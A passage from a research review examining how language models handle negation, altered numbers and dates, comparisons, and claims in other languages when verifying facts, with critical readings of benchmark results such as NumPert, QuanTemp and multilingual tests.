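The correction also occurs in failed cases, but more weakly. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer. Artificially strengthening the correction overturned about 42% of the repeated answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a strongly favored answer can outweigh the correction, which would explain the link with confidence. Their follow-up doesn't confirm this. In all four models, the heads they had linked to recalling the original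 answer gave it no more support in failures than in successes.

Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to correct itself more strongly where it had been more confident. Repetition fell from 42% to 3% on PopQA and from 53% to 15% on the other benchmarks, with little loss on general tests.

### Overridden or too weak?

*This is not a Dataset* (2023), a large negation benchmark, found that language models relied heavily on superficial cues when sentences contained negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues located one such cue inside the model. They gave six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores the models gave to a right and a wrong next word, such as "mammal" and "frog".

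Without "not", the models gave the right word the higher probability 92% to 97% of the time. With "not", they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding "not" did shift the odds towards the right word in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not by enough to make it the more likely word.

Zhou and colleagues then blocked attention in the later layers, so that the end of the prompt could no longer draw on the words before it. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. They suggest that some late attention heads promote words commonly associated with "amphibian" whether or not "not" precedes it, and so override a correct result from earlier layers. This shortcut can explain only part of the failure, because about a third of the answers were still wrong even at the best layer for each model, which was chosen on the same sentences.

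The earlier layers push down the unwanted word and also combine "not" with the word it negates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers turned "not gas" into something close to "solid". A language model used as an annotator found promoted words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and it found suppressed words related to the original concept in just over 30%.

The two studies agree that models detect "not", weaken the old answer and promote a new one. They disagree about why the old answer survives. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a competing process in the later layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues find that the correction itself can be too weak or can favour the wrong answer. One study describes the new answer as a concept built from the negated phrase, while the other describes it as an answer the model habitually favours.

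The prompts may explain some of this. "Not a gas" leaves few alternatives, so a model can plausibly represent them as a concept, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city. Both causes could also be present in the same model. Applying both interventions to the same failed prompts would show how much each contributes.

### Negated claims checked against evidence

A verifier has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to compare a statement with the evidence and take account of the "not", without coming up with "Paris" itself. But having text to consult did not solve the problem in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds supply documents about invented worlds, so a model cannot recall the answers, and all eight models had higher repetition on SynthWorlds than on PopQA. The SynthWorlds percentages are rough because it contributed only 840 pairs in total.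 The models also still had to produce an answer, not a verdict.

The closest test of verdicts comes from hallucination detection, in which a model judges whether a text contains false or unsupported content. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (October 2025), Seo, Moon and Lim had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each text to reverse its correct label. They kept only texts that three further GPT-4o runs accepted, and checked all 1,950 by hand. Most of the texts came with source material to judge them against. The table below gives percentage accuracy before and after negation on three sets of 400 texts, each half true and half false, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns pool the negated texts from all three sets.

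| Model | Answers to questions | Dialogue | Summaries | False negated texts judged correctly | True negated texts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 84.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 70.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 96.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 77.8 | 6.2 |

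Mistral called nearly all the negated text hallucinated (last two columns), which is why its accuracy there was near chance, at about 51%. The other models also leaned toward "hallucinated". In a separate set of biography sentences, half were false before negation and half were false after it, yet negation raised Llama 3's share of "hallucinated" verdicts from 36% to 89% and Mistral's from 25% to 62%. This is much the same error as the FEVER shortcut, in models that nobody had fine-tuned on the task.

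Seo and colleagues scored the two versions in each pair separately, so the share of pairs a model got entirely right is uncertain. For Llama 3 on dialogue, it is between 23% and 45%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3's average on the negated texts in the table from 42% to 53% but left the other three models' averages about the same.

Some of these errors may instead reflect caution about missing evidence. The labels allow only "hallucinated" or "true", with no verdict for missing evidence. A text can count as hallucinated because the source doesn't mention what it asserts, and adding "not" leaves it still unsupported, as with the museum whose opening date is all we know. The researchers checked the negated texts against real-world facts as well as the supplied material, so a text could be true even if the source didn't address its claim. A model that rejected such a text would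 be a careful verifier by FEVER's standards. Repeating the test with a third verdict for missing evidence would separate this caution from a bias against "not".

Four models with at most eight billion parameters are a narrow basis for judging prompted verifiers in general, but their results show that prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it doesn't by itself remove the old weakness. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on negated questions are a reason to test them on negated claims, but can't be used to estimate how well they would do.

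There is even less evidence on the other two kinds of change. Seo and colleagues excluded double negatives and rewrote two that remained. They replaced a small share of the negated texts, apparently about a tenth, with versions that use words such as "hardly", "incorrect" and "impossible", but the results are hard to trust. Qwen3's three accuracies are identical to those in the main experiment. Llama 3's accuracy on answers fell by another ten points, which the replaced texts could explain only if the model had judged nearly all of them correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

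We found no tests of prompted verifiers on antonym pairs such as "raised" and "lowered", or on double negations that cancel out. Ghosh and colleagues' swapped objects are the closest to an antonym test because they also change a fact without using a negation word, but the scores given above are for Llama 2, a 2023 model family.

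## Numbers, dates and comparisons

A wrong number can make a claim false even when every other word is accurate, so a verifier that matches claims to evidence by topic and wording will miss the error. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) reports that 36% of the statements worth checking in a collection of US presidential debates involved quantities.

### Real claims with altered numbers

V and colleagues gathered 15,514 claims containing numbers or dates from 45 fact-checking organisations. About 58% are false, 19% are true and the rest are "conflicting", meaning partly right. One false claim says that under a Republican tax plan, American families making $86,000 would "see avg tax increase of $794". Both figures appear in the evidence, but only 8 million of the nearly 122 million households in the lower income groups would pay the increase. A fact-checker therefore can't verify a claim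 just by finding its numbers in the evidence.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, took 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, altered the numbers in six ways and checked the results by hand. They gave each model a claim with its evidence and asked whether the claim was true or false. The table shows what each change does to a number in a true claim.

| Change | Original | Claim should stay true | Claim should become false |
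|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | (no such version) | 423,823 |
| Masking | 100,000 | (no such version) | ###### |
| Negative value | 4% | (no such version) | -4% |

False claims keep the label "false" after every change. The models usually judged these with over 90% accuracy, so the true claims are more informative. The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on true claims that a change made false and on unchanged true claims. GPT-5 reasoned step by step before answering, while Gemini and Qwen had that feature switched off. The columns marked "with examples" come from a prompt that included one altered claim of each type.

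| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini, with examples | Qwen3-32B | Qwen, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 86.4 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 73.7 |
| Approximation | 93.5 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 78.2 | 89.4 |
| Range | 92.0 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Random replacement | 89.2 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Negative value | 33.3 | 54.9 | 74.5 | 43.1 | 76.5 |
| Masking | 19.7 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 | 67.6 |
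| None (claim still true) | 76.2 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 79.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini caught most of the plainly wrong numbers. Qwen had more trouble with numbers written as words, where the wrong figure is only 10% too high. Turning on its reasoning, however, raised its score on these from 58.8% to 78.2%.

A model that tends to answer "false" has an advantage here, because every altered claim in the table is false. Gemini, for example, rejected 93.1% of the wrong ranges but accepted only 43.9% of the true claims in which a correct range had replaced the exact figure, so it judged both versions correctly for at most 44% of the claims. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Gemini on wrong ranges but accepted 73.4% of the correct ones, so it judged both versions correctly for at least 65%.

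The examples in the prompt have the same bias, since all six are labeled "false". They helped Qwen most, but its accuracy on correct ranges dropped from 62.2% to 44.4%, so some of its gain probably came from answering "false" more often. Gemini's smaller gains look more genuine, because its accuracy on correct ranges rose to 53.2%. A fairer prompt would also include altered claims that are still true.

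Aarnes and Setty also read the reasoning that Gemini and Qwen wrote when reasoning was turned on. When the prompt had no examples, the models often dismissed a minus sign as a misplaced hyphen and treated a masked number as a blank to fill in from the evidence. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning. Qwen averaged 876 tokens for wrong answers and 397 for right ones. On one claim about 34,000 veterans, it wrote nearly 7,000 tokens, including 198 repetitions of the evidence's figure, 23,000. The longer reasoning may not cause the errors, since a hard claim can lead to both.

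### Is a claim with a hidden number false?

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, October 2026) repeated the six changes with newer models. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% on true claims made false. It scored 17.0% on masked numbers, 39.2% on negative numbers, and between 86.1% and 93.4% on the other four changes. These scores are all within six points of GPT-5's from the year before.

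Leaving out masked and negative numbers, and weighting the other changes by their number of claims, gives

(139 × 92.7 + 216 × 86.1 + 190 × 93.4 + 216 × 90.1) ÷ 761 = 90.3%.

This figure is approximate because the published scores exclude the about 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers that were not in the required format. But it gives a very different impression from 74.0%, so how to interpret the average depends on whether the labels for masked and negative numbers are right.

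The label for masked numbers is doubtful. "The unemployment rate fell to ####" gives no rate for the evidence to contradict. The natural response is that the claim cannot be checked, but the models could only answer true or false. "True" is still a bad answer, because it confirms a figure that was never stated.

GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have treated most masked claims as if the number were still there. It rejected 21.9% of the unaltered true claims. If it had overlooked every mask, it would have rejected the same share of masked claims and scored 21.9%, close to its actual 17.0%. The low score shows that the model fails to flag missing numbers, which ordinary software could do by searching for the mask symbols. It gives no evidence that the model compares numbers badly.

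The label for negative numbers is sounder, since earnings growth of -5% is the opposite of 5%. But an unemployment rate can't be negative, so a reader might reasonably take the minus sign for a typo. The score is also based on only about 50 claims, so its margin of error is roughly ±13 points.

GPT-5.4 Pro is also biased towards "false". It rejected 22% of unaltered true claims but accepted only 5% of unaltered false ones. This bias can explain only a small part of the 90%, because a model with the same bias that ignored the numbers would score about 22%. Some of the rejected true claims may also have had inadequate evidence or doubtful labels.

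### Training on altered claims

Aarnes and Setty also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a prompt alone, after fine-tuning on unaltered claims, and after fine-tuning on an equal mix of unaltered and altered claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Verifier | True claims, unaltered | True claims made false | True claims reworded but still true | False claims, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
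| GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted | 78.1 | 74.0 | 80.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 86.4 | 62.8 | 84.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | 95.8 | 8.7 | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both | 93.2 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 98.1 |

The model trained on unaltered claims correctly judged 95.8% of the original true claims and 96.7% of the original false ones, which would be excellent results on an ordinary benchmark. But when the number in a true claim was changed, the model almost always still accepted the claim. It scored 8.7% on these altered claims, compared with the 4.2% it would have scored if it had ignored the numbers entirely.

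Aarnes and Setty conclude that training taught the model to confirm a claim's surface form, because the training data included no plausible claims whose only fault was a number that contradicted the evidence. This explains the model's errors on the altered claims, but not how it recognised the original false ones. It may have learned clues from the evidence, which consists of text from fact-checkers' articles. Aarnes and Setty removed the summaries of the verdicts, but an article debunking a claim still reads differently from one confirming it, and editing the claim doesn't change the article's tone. The model might also have learned clues in the claims themselves, as BERT did on FEVER. Training one model on the evidence alone and another on the claims alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

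The shortcut came from the fine-tuning, because the same model scored 62.8% with only a prompt, or about 81% excluding masked and negative numbers. A modern language model can therefore develop the same weakness as older fine-tuned verifiers if its training examples reward the shortcut.

After training on altered claims, the small Qwen model no longer showed the weakness on this test and beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 24 points. Without masked and negative numbers, the lead shrinks to about 7 points (97.0% against 90.3%). Qwen's training data included masked claims labelled "false", a convention that GPT-5.4 Pro would have had to guess.

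A model could also learn to spot signs of editing without comparing any quantities. Aarnes and Setty argue against this because training helped most when the new number was close to the old one. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points when the two were within 10% of each other, but by only 2.9 points when they were more than 100% apart. However, the prompted model already scored 96.7% on the most distant numbers, so its accuracy there could rise by at most 3.3 points. Training removed 88% of the errors on those numbers and 62% on the nearest ones, which weakens the argument.

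### Unfamiliar changes, Spanish claims and revised evidence

Aarnes and Setty trained each model without one kind of change, then tested it on that kind to see whether the training carried over. The table compares these models with the prompted one.

| Change left out of training | Claims made false: prompted | Claims made false: trained | Claims still true: prompted | Claims still true: trained |
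|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85.1 | 97.8 | 80.5 | 54.0 |
| Range | 82.4 | 95.3 | 85.3 | 65.8 |
| Digits to words | 69.6 | 62.0 | 87.4 | 93.1 |
| Random replacement | 87.0 | 94.0 | (none) | (none) |
| Negative value | 27.3 | 67.3 | (none) | (none) |
| Masking | 8.9 | 13.4 | (none) | (none) |

The gains extend to unseen changes less fully than the paper's summary suggests. Training helped little with masked numbers and made the model worse at catching wrong numbers written as words. The model seemed to get much better at catching wrong approximations and ranges, but it also began to reject many correct ones. This problem was more extreme in a model trained only on random replacements, which rejected 93.7% of wrong ranges but accepted only 18.4% of correct ones, so it had mostly learned to reject ranges.

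The gains carried over to Spanish without any Spanish training. Accuracy on true claims that had been altered to make them false rose from 73.7% to 97.1%, although the prompted model gave a usable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims. Accuracy on claims that stayed true was about 79% with or without training.

The gap between the two models was larger when the evidence was changed instead of the claim. The 2021 dataset VitaminC pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which a changed number reverses the verdict, and counted how often a model judged both versions correctly. Prompted Qwen3-8B did so for 84.3% of the pairs, while the model trained on altered QuanTemp claims did so for 54.5%.

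The trained model's mistakes were mostly confirmations of false claims. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works for most of the altered claims but not for one that sets a minimum. Describing this mistake in the prompt raised its score to 69.2%, still well below the untrained model's.

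Training on VitaminC raised the score on the VitaminC pairs to 96.6%, but that model scored only 80.9% on the QuanTemp test. Training on both datasets gave 97.2% on the VitaminC pairs and 98.2% on QuanTemp. Developers therefore need training examples with altered claims and examples with altered evidence, because training on altered claims does not prepare a verifier for altered evidence.

### "More than" and "the first to"

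Some of the training labels may have encouraged the mistake about the $25 million. Aarnes and Setty give changing "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed" as an example of an edit that makes a claim false. But if over 30 million people filed, then over 15 million did, so the new claim is literally true. In their 2025 paper, they also treat as false a claim that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities, although the evidence gives 1.1 million out of 2.5 million. It is unclear how many such labels there are.

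A sound test must account for the direction of the comparison. If a film grossed $30 million, then "more than $25 million" and "more than $10 million" are both true, and "more than $35 million" is false. The tester should therefore use claims with numbers above and below the one in the evidence, including some close to it.

V and colleagues concluded in 2024 that comparisons were among the hardest numerical claims. Their best method for finding evidence, paired with a fine-tuned RoBERTa verifier, had a weighted F1 of 53.4 on comparisons and 78.0 on claims they classed as temporal. Weighted F1 gives common verdicts more influence, and the two groups have different mixes of verdicts. Always answering "false" scores 63.0 on the temporal claims and 16.3 on the comparisons, which implies that about 74% of the temporal claims and 33% of the comparisons are false.

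The difference is smaller in macro-F1, which gives each verdict equal weight. With evidence taken from the fact-checkers' own articles, the fine-tuned verifier scored 60.7 on comparisons and 60.9 on statistical claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted with solved examples, scored 51.1 on comparisons and between 50.9 and 53.4 on the other groups. Finding the evidence seems to have been harder. When V and colleagues searched with questions derived from the claim instead of the claim itself, macro-F1 on comparisons rose from 40.7 to 53.6, the largest gain of any group. The models are old, and the automatic sorting into groups was right for only about 80% of the claims that V and colleagues checked.

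A claim that someone was "the first to" do something is harder to support than an ordinary comparison. A single earlier case refutes it, so supporting it requires a source that rules out all earlier cases. Evidence that Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911 and Robert Scott in 1912 shows that Amundsen got there before Scott, but not that he was the first person there. A verifier that treats the earliest date in its evidence as the earliest ever will give too many "supported" verdicts. There appears to be no published test of prompted verifiers on this kind of claim.

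### Dates and the order of events

In the FactEval study, Mamta and Cocarascu report that all their models were less accurate on claims that mention a date or time. The gap was as large as 11 points for Llama 3 8B with examples in its prompt (57.5% against 68.7%), but under 1 point for Mistral 7B without examples. However, Gemma 7B was about 2 points more accurate on dated claims in two of its three sets of results. The comparison is also indirect, because a claim can mention a date without depending on it. QuanTemp has the same problem. One of its temporal claims, that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song, does not depend on the year.

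Changing the date itself would be a better test, but *NumPert*'s method doesn't work well for dates. It approximates a date by rounding it to the nearest decade, so "2008" becomes "about 2010" and the claim is supposed to stay true. To make a claim false, it multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding. This turns 2008 into years from about 1000 to about 3010, which a model could reject without reading the evidence. Neither of Aarnes and Setty's papers reports results for dates separately, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 90% is little evidence of whether it would notice a change from 2008 to 2009.

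Words such as "before" and "after" add another step, because the verifier has to find two dates and compare them. *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (2024) describes a method that splits a claim into events and has a language model check each one, including its timing. The method treats the claim as refuted if any event is wrong. Checking each event's timing separately can miss an error in their order. Suppose a museum opened a new wing in 2018 and raised its fee in 2019. The claim that it raised the fee before opening the wing is false, although both events happened. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) addresses this by arranging the events in the claim and the evidence on timelines and comparing their order.

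Claims about numbers, dates and comparisons are easy to alter in a controlled way. If a claim says that one event happened before another, and they happened at different times, replacing "before" with "after" or swapping the events reverses the correct verdict. Doing both preserves it. No results from such a test on the latest models seem to be available, but related work gives reason to run one. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) reports that language models answer inconsistently when questions refer to the same time in different ways. New test material is also available. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) provides a new version of QuanTemp with relevant evidence for each claim, and *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) announces a contest task on numerical and temporal claims.

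The date of the evidence can matter as much as the date in the claim, since a figure that was right in 2019 may be out of date by 2021. In *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), three large language models answered questions about changing facts 17 to 25 points more accurately when the evidence included dates. A search-enabled verifier that discards publication dates could lose accuracy in the same way, although the paper's task was not claim verification.

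To check a claim about a trend, a model must also decide which years to compare. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) contains 304 real claims that can be checked against yearly statistics, such as emissions or economic output. The model chooses the relevant statistics, countries and years, then gives one of the four verdicts used in AVeriTeC. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 63.6% of the time. About 54% of the claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored about ten points lower.

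The choice of years can change the verdict. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini used figures from 1990 to 2019 and judged the claim supported. The human annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures sharply, and disagreed. Gemini's accuracy therefore depends on its choice of evidence as well as its reasoning. Giving it the annotators' years would show how much of the error comes from each.

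## Other languages, translation and mixed-language claims

An accurate translation of a claim states the same fact and should get the same verdict, so translation is a label-preserving perturbation. It can still change names, word order and number formats. In German, Munich becomes München, and 1,250 becomes 1.250, which an English reader could take for one and a quarter. The model may also handle the new language less well. *XFEVER* (2023) applied this perturbation to FEVER, using DeepL to translate claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese while keeping the original labels.

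### The claim's language and the evidence's language

A verifier can fail in another language because it misunderstands the claim, misunderstands the evidence or never finds the evidence. *ORBIT* (Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues, 2026) separated the first two causes by translating claims and evidence independently. It tested Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model that reads text and images, on claims with gold evidence and kept the images the same throughout. With all the text in English, the model chose the correct verdict from three options 55.0% of the time. The table gives its accuracy in per cent after machine translation.

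| Language | Claim and evidence translated | Only the evidence translated | Only the claim translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 54.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Japanese | 50.0 | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Javanese | 45.2 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Welsh | 42.5 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Māori | 35.4 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| Tigrinya | 35.0 | 37.0 | 40.1 |

Guessing would score 33.3%, so the model could barely use Māori or Tigrinya evidence. The language of the evidence matters only somewhat more than the language of the claim, though Trieu and colleagues call it the dominant cause. Tigrinya evidence lowered the score by 18 points, and a Tigrinya claim lowered it by 15. The evidence is also longer than the claim, so both the model and the translation software have more chances to make mistakes. Some of the loss may come from bad translations into languages the software handles poorly.

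*AfrIFact* (2026), a dataset covering ten African languages and English, tests each stage of fact-checking, including the search for evidence. Even the best search models were poor at matching text in one language to text in another, and health documents were harder to find than those on news or culture. Better search alone would not be enough, because language models also struggled to give the right verdict. Solved examples in the prompt did improve one 14-billion-parameter model's performance by up to 43%.

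### Fewer "refuted" verdicts in Greek and Romanian

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 190 real claims in each of four languages. The evidence was a fact-checker's article on the claim, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English. The table gives the reported accuracy, in per cent, with the evidence intact.

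| Model | English | German | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 64.2 | 17.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 63.7 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 34.2 | 42.6 |

Llama's performance seems to drop sharply in Romanian, but the measure makes this hard to interpret. No claim in any language is labelled "supported". Shah writes that only claims labelled "refuted" were scored, and that only the answer "refuted" counted as right. The percentages do not fit that rule, because Llama's German score of 70.5% is 134 out of 190, yet only 109 German claims are labelled "refuted".

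The score may count "refuted" answers on all 190 claims, in which case at least 25 of Llama's German successes contradict the label. Or it may be ordinary accuracy, which also gives credit for correctly answering that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. In that case, always answering "refuted" would score 95% in English and 90% in Romanian, far above both models. Either way, the score depends heavily on how often a model answers "refuted", as Shah acknowledges.

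The paper does not report what Llama answered instead, which matters because "not enough evidence" is a cautious answer to a false Romanian claim, while "supported" endorses it. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *SWORD* how a model's default answer can change with the language. They turned 500 facts from the database Wikidata into true statements, made false versions by swapping one of the items, and asked models to judge both in eight languages without evidence. The false statements in this table replace the right item with a plausible wrong one.

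| Model | Language | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 85.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | English | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Korean | 21.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67.2 | 89.2 |

Llama, which does not officially support Korean, accepts most Korean statements, whether true or false, while Qwen3 rejects most of them. Llama is therefore more accurate in Korean than in English on true statements, but does very badly on false ones. It also got worse at telling true from false in Korean, where its average over the two columns is 59%, compared with 78% in English. If Llama leans towards "true" in Romanian as well, Shah's data would show a similar collapse in accuracy, and adding supported claims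 would reveal the bias. Gemini's results changed little, but it had an advantage because it wrote the statements.

The language sets in Shah's comparison are also very unlikely to be translations of one another, since the English set has 181 refuted claims and the German set has 109. Some of the difference in results between languages may therefore come from some claims being harder than others.

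### Is "refuted" still right after the evidence changes?

Shah also damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, altering details in those sentences, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Each change had a 40% and a 70% version. Altering details did the most harm, cutting Llama's English score from 80.0% to 22.1% in the 40% version and 16.8% in the 70% version. The 40% version of deleting the most similar sentences lowered it to 55.8%.

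Not all of these drops come from model errors. Suppose the claim is that a city banned diesel cars, and an article refutes it by explaining that the city only restricted them at night. An edit that makes the article say the city banned them turns the evidence into support for the claim, and an edit that deletes the explanation may leave the evidence inconclusive. Shah told the models to base their reasoning on the evidence but kept the original labels, so a careful verifier would be marked wrong for following the instructions.

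Two stronger language models also graded the explanations on criteria such as logic and use of the evidence supplied. With one of them as grader, Llama's English average fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the heavier alterations. Shah suspects that such grading underestimates the damage, but one would also expect a smaller drop if Llama was often following the altered text. Llama's explanations still got worse. Shah graded a sample of 15 English answers by hand before seeing the models' grades, and the average fell from 17.7 to 13.3.

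The paper's conclusion that losses grow in languages with fewer resources does not hold for Llama when details in the evidence are altered. With intact evidence, Llama scored 62 points higher in English than in Romanian. After the heavier alterations, the gap could be at most 17 points, because the English score had fallen to 16.8%.

### Thirty languages, different claims

For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had investigated between 2007 and 2024. They asked five models to label the claims "true", "false" or "no verdict" without giving them any evidence, so the results reflect what the models learned in training or can infer from the wording.

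| Model | Accuracy (%) | No verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 25.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4 | 36.7 |

GPT-4o judged only 57% of the claims, so its accuracy figure must exclude those it declined to judge. It therefore gave the right verdict on about 42% of all claims. If the other figures were calculated the same way, GPT-3.5 was right on about 58%.

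Saju and colleagues analysed the effect of language in detail only for GPT-3.5. Its error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims, so they also ran a regression that controlled for features such as the claim's age and style. The odds of an error were about 2.3 times as high in Arabic as in English, 2 times as high in Italian and 1.7 times as high in Polish. All three are widely written languages, so a shortage of training text probably isn't the whole explanation.

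The effect in the paper's title was larger than any of these. Every model was less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, and the odds of an error were 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into these two groups, and one of the published "opinions" is a notorious factual claim, written in German, that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. The researchers found only two sorting mistakes in a sample of 50, but if the "opinions" include many well-known falsehoods, they would be easier to judge for reasons unrelated to style.

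### Does the gap narrow with size?

A fair comparison needs the same claims in every language. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tested models on the same 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They again gave the models no evidence. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a general leaning towards "true" or "false" does not affect the score.

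The last column below gives the attack success rate of translation, meaning the share of correct English verdicts that became wrong in another language.

| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, average of the others | Correct verdicts lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 12.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 11.7 |
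| Gemma 2 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 10.5 |

The gap narrows with size in all three families with two models here, from 0.117 to 0.014 in Llama's case. But across families, a larger model can have a larger gap. DeepSeek 67B scored only 0.642 in Arabic, and with Arabic counted, its gap is slightly larger than that of Gemma 2 9B, a model about a seventh of its size. The paper gives DeepSeek's average outside English as 0.861, which matches its scores only if Arabic is left out, and the 11.8% probably leaves it out too. The table includes Arabic.

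In Saju and colleagues' study, the smaller Llama even beat the larger one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 8B version they list is the base model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions.

Part of the gap comes from information that is present in a model's internal activity but missing from its answers. Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a claim is true. For Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, the classifier scored 0.871, while the model's own answers scored 0.523, close to chance. Shifting and rotating the Arabic activity to line up with the English raised the score of the model's answers to 0.841.

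None of these eight models is newer than January 2025. The closest evidence on larger, recent models is about politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models answered questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. The percentages fit a sample of only 48 votes, and a model can be consistently wrong, but they suggest that the leading models' answers depend much less on the language of the question than Llama's and Mistral's do. I found no comparable test of the leading models as verifiers, with claims and evidence in languages such as Māori or Tigrinya.

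### Translation as a remedy and as a disguise

The obvious remedy is to translate everything into English first. In Shah's test, this raised Llama's score from 17.9% to 50.5% on the Romanian claims and from 24.7% to 64.2% on the Greek ones. Qwen gained much less, getting 16 more claims right in Romanian and 8 more in Greek. Comparing scores before and after translation is sounder than comparing languages, because the claims are the same. But the scores still depend on how often the models answer "refuted", so part of Llama's gain may come from giving that answer about as often as it does in English. Shah attributes the remaining gap with the English score to context lost in translation, though the English claims may have been easier.

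Shah describes translating the claims but doesn't mention translating the evidence. In Trieu and colleagues' results, having both in English helps much more than having only one. For a Māori claim with Māori evidence, using English for the claim adds 3 points, using it for the evidence adds 7, and using it for both adds 20. These gains are upper limits because the English text was the original, and a real translation from Māori would contain errors. Training may also carry over between languages without translation. Aarnes and Setty's training on altered numbers in English improved verdicts in Spanish.

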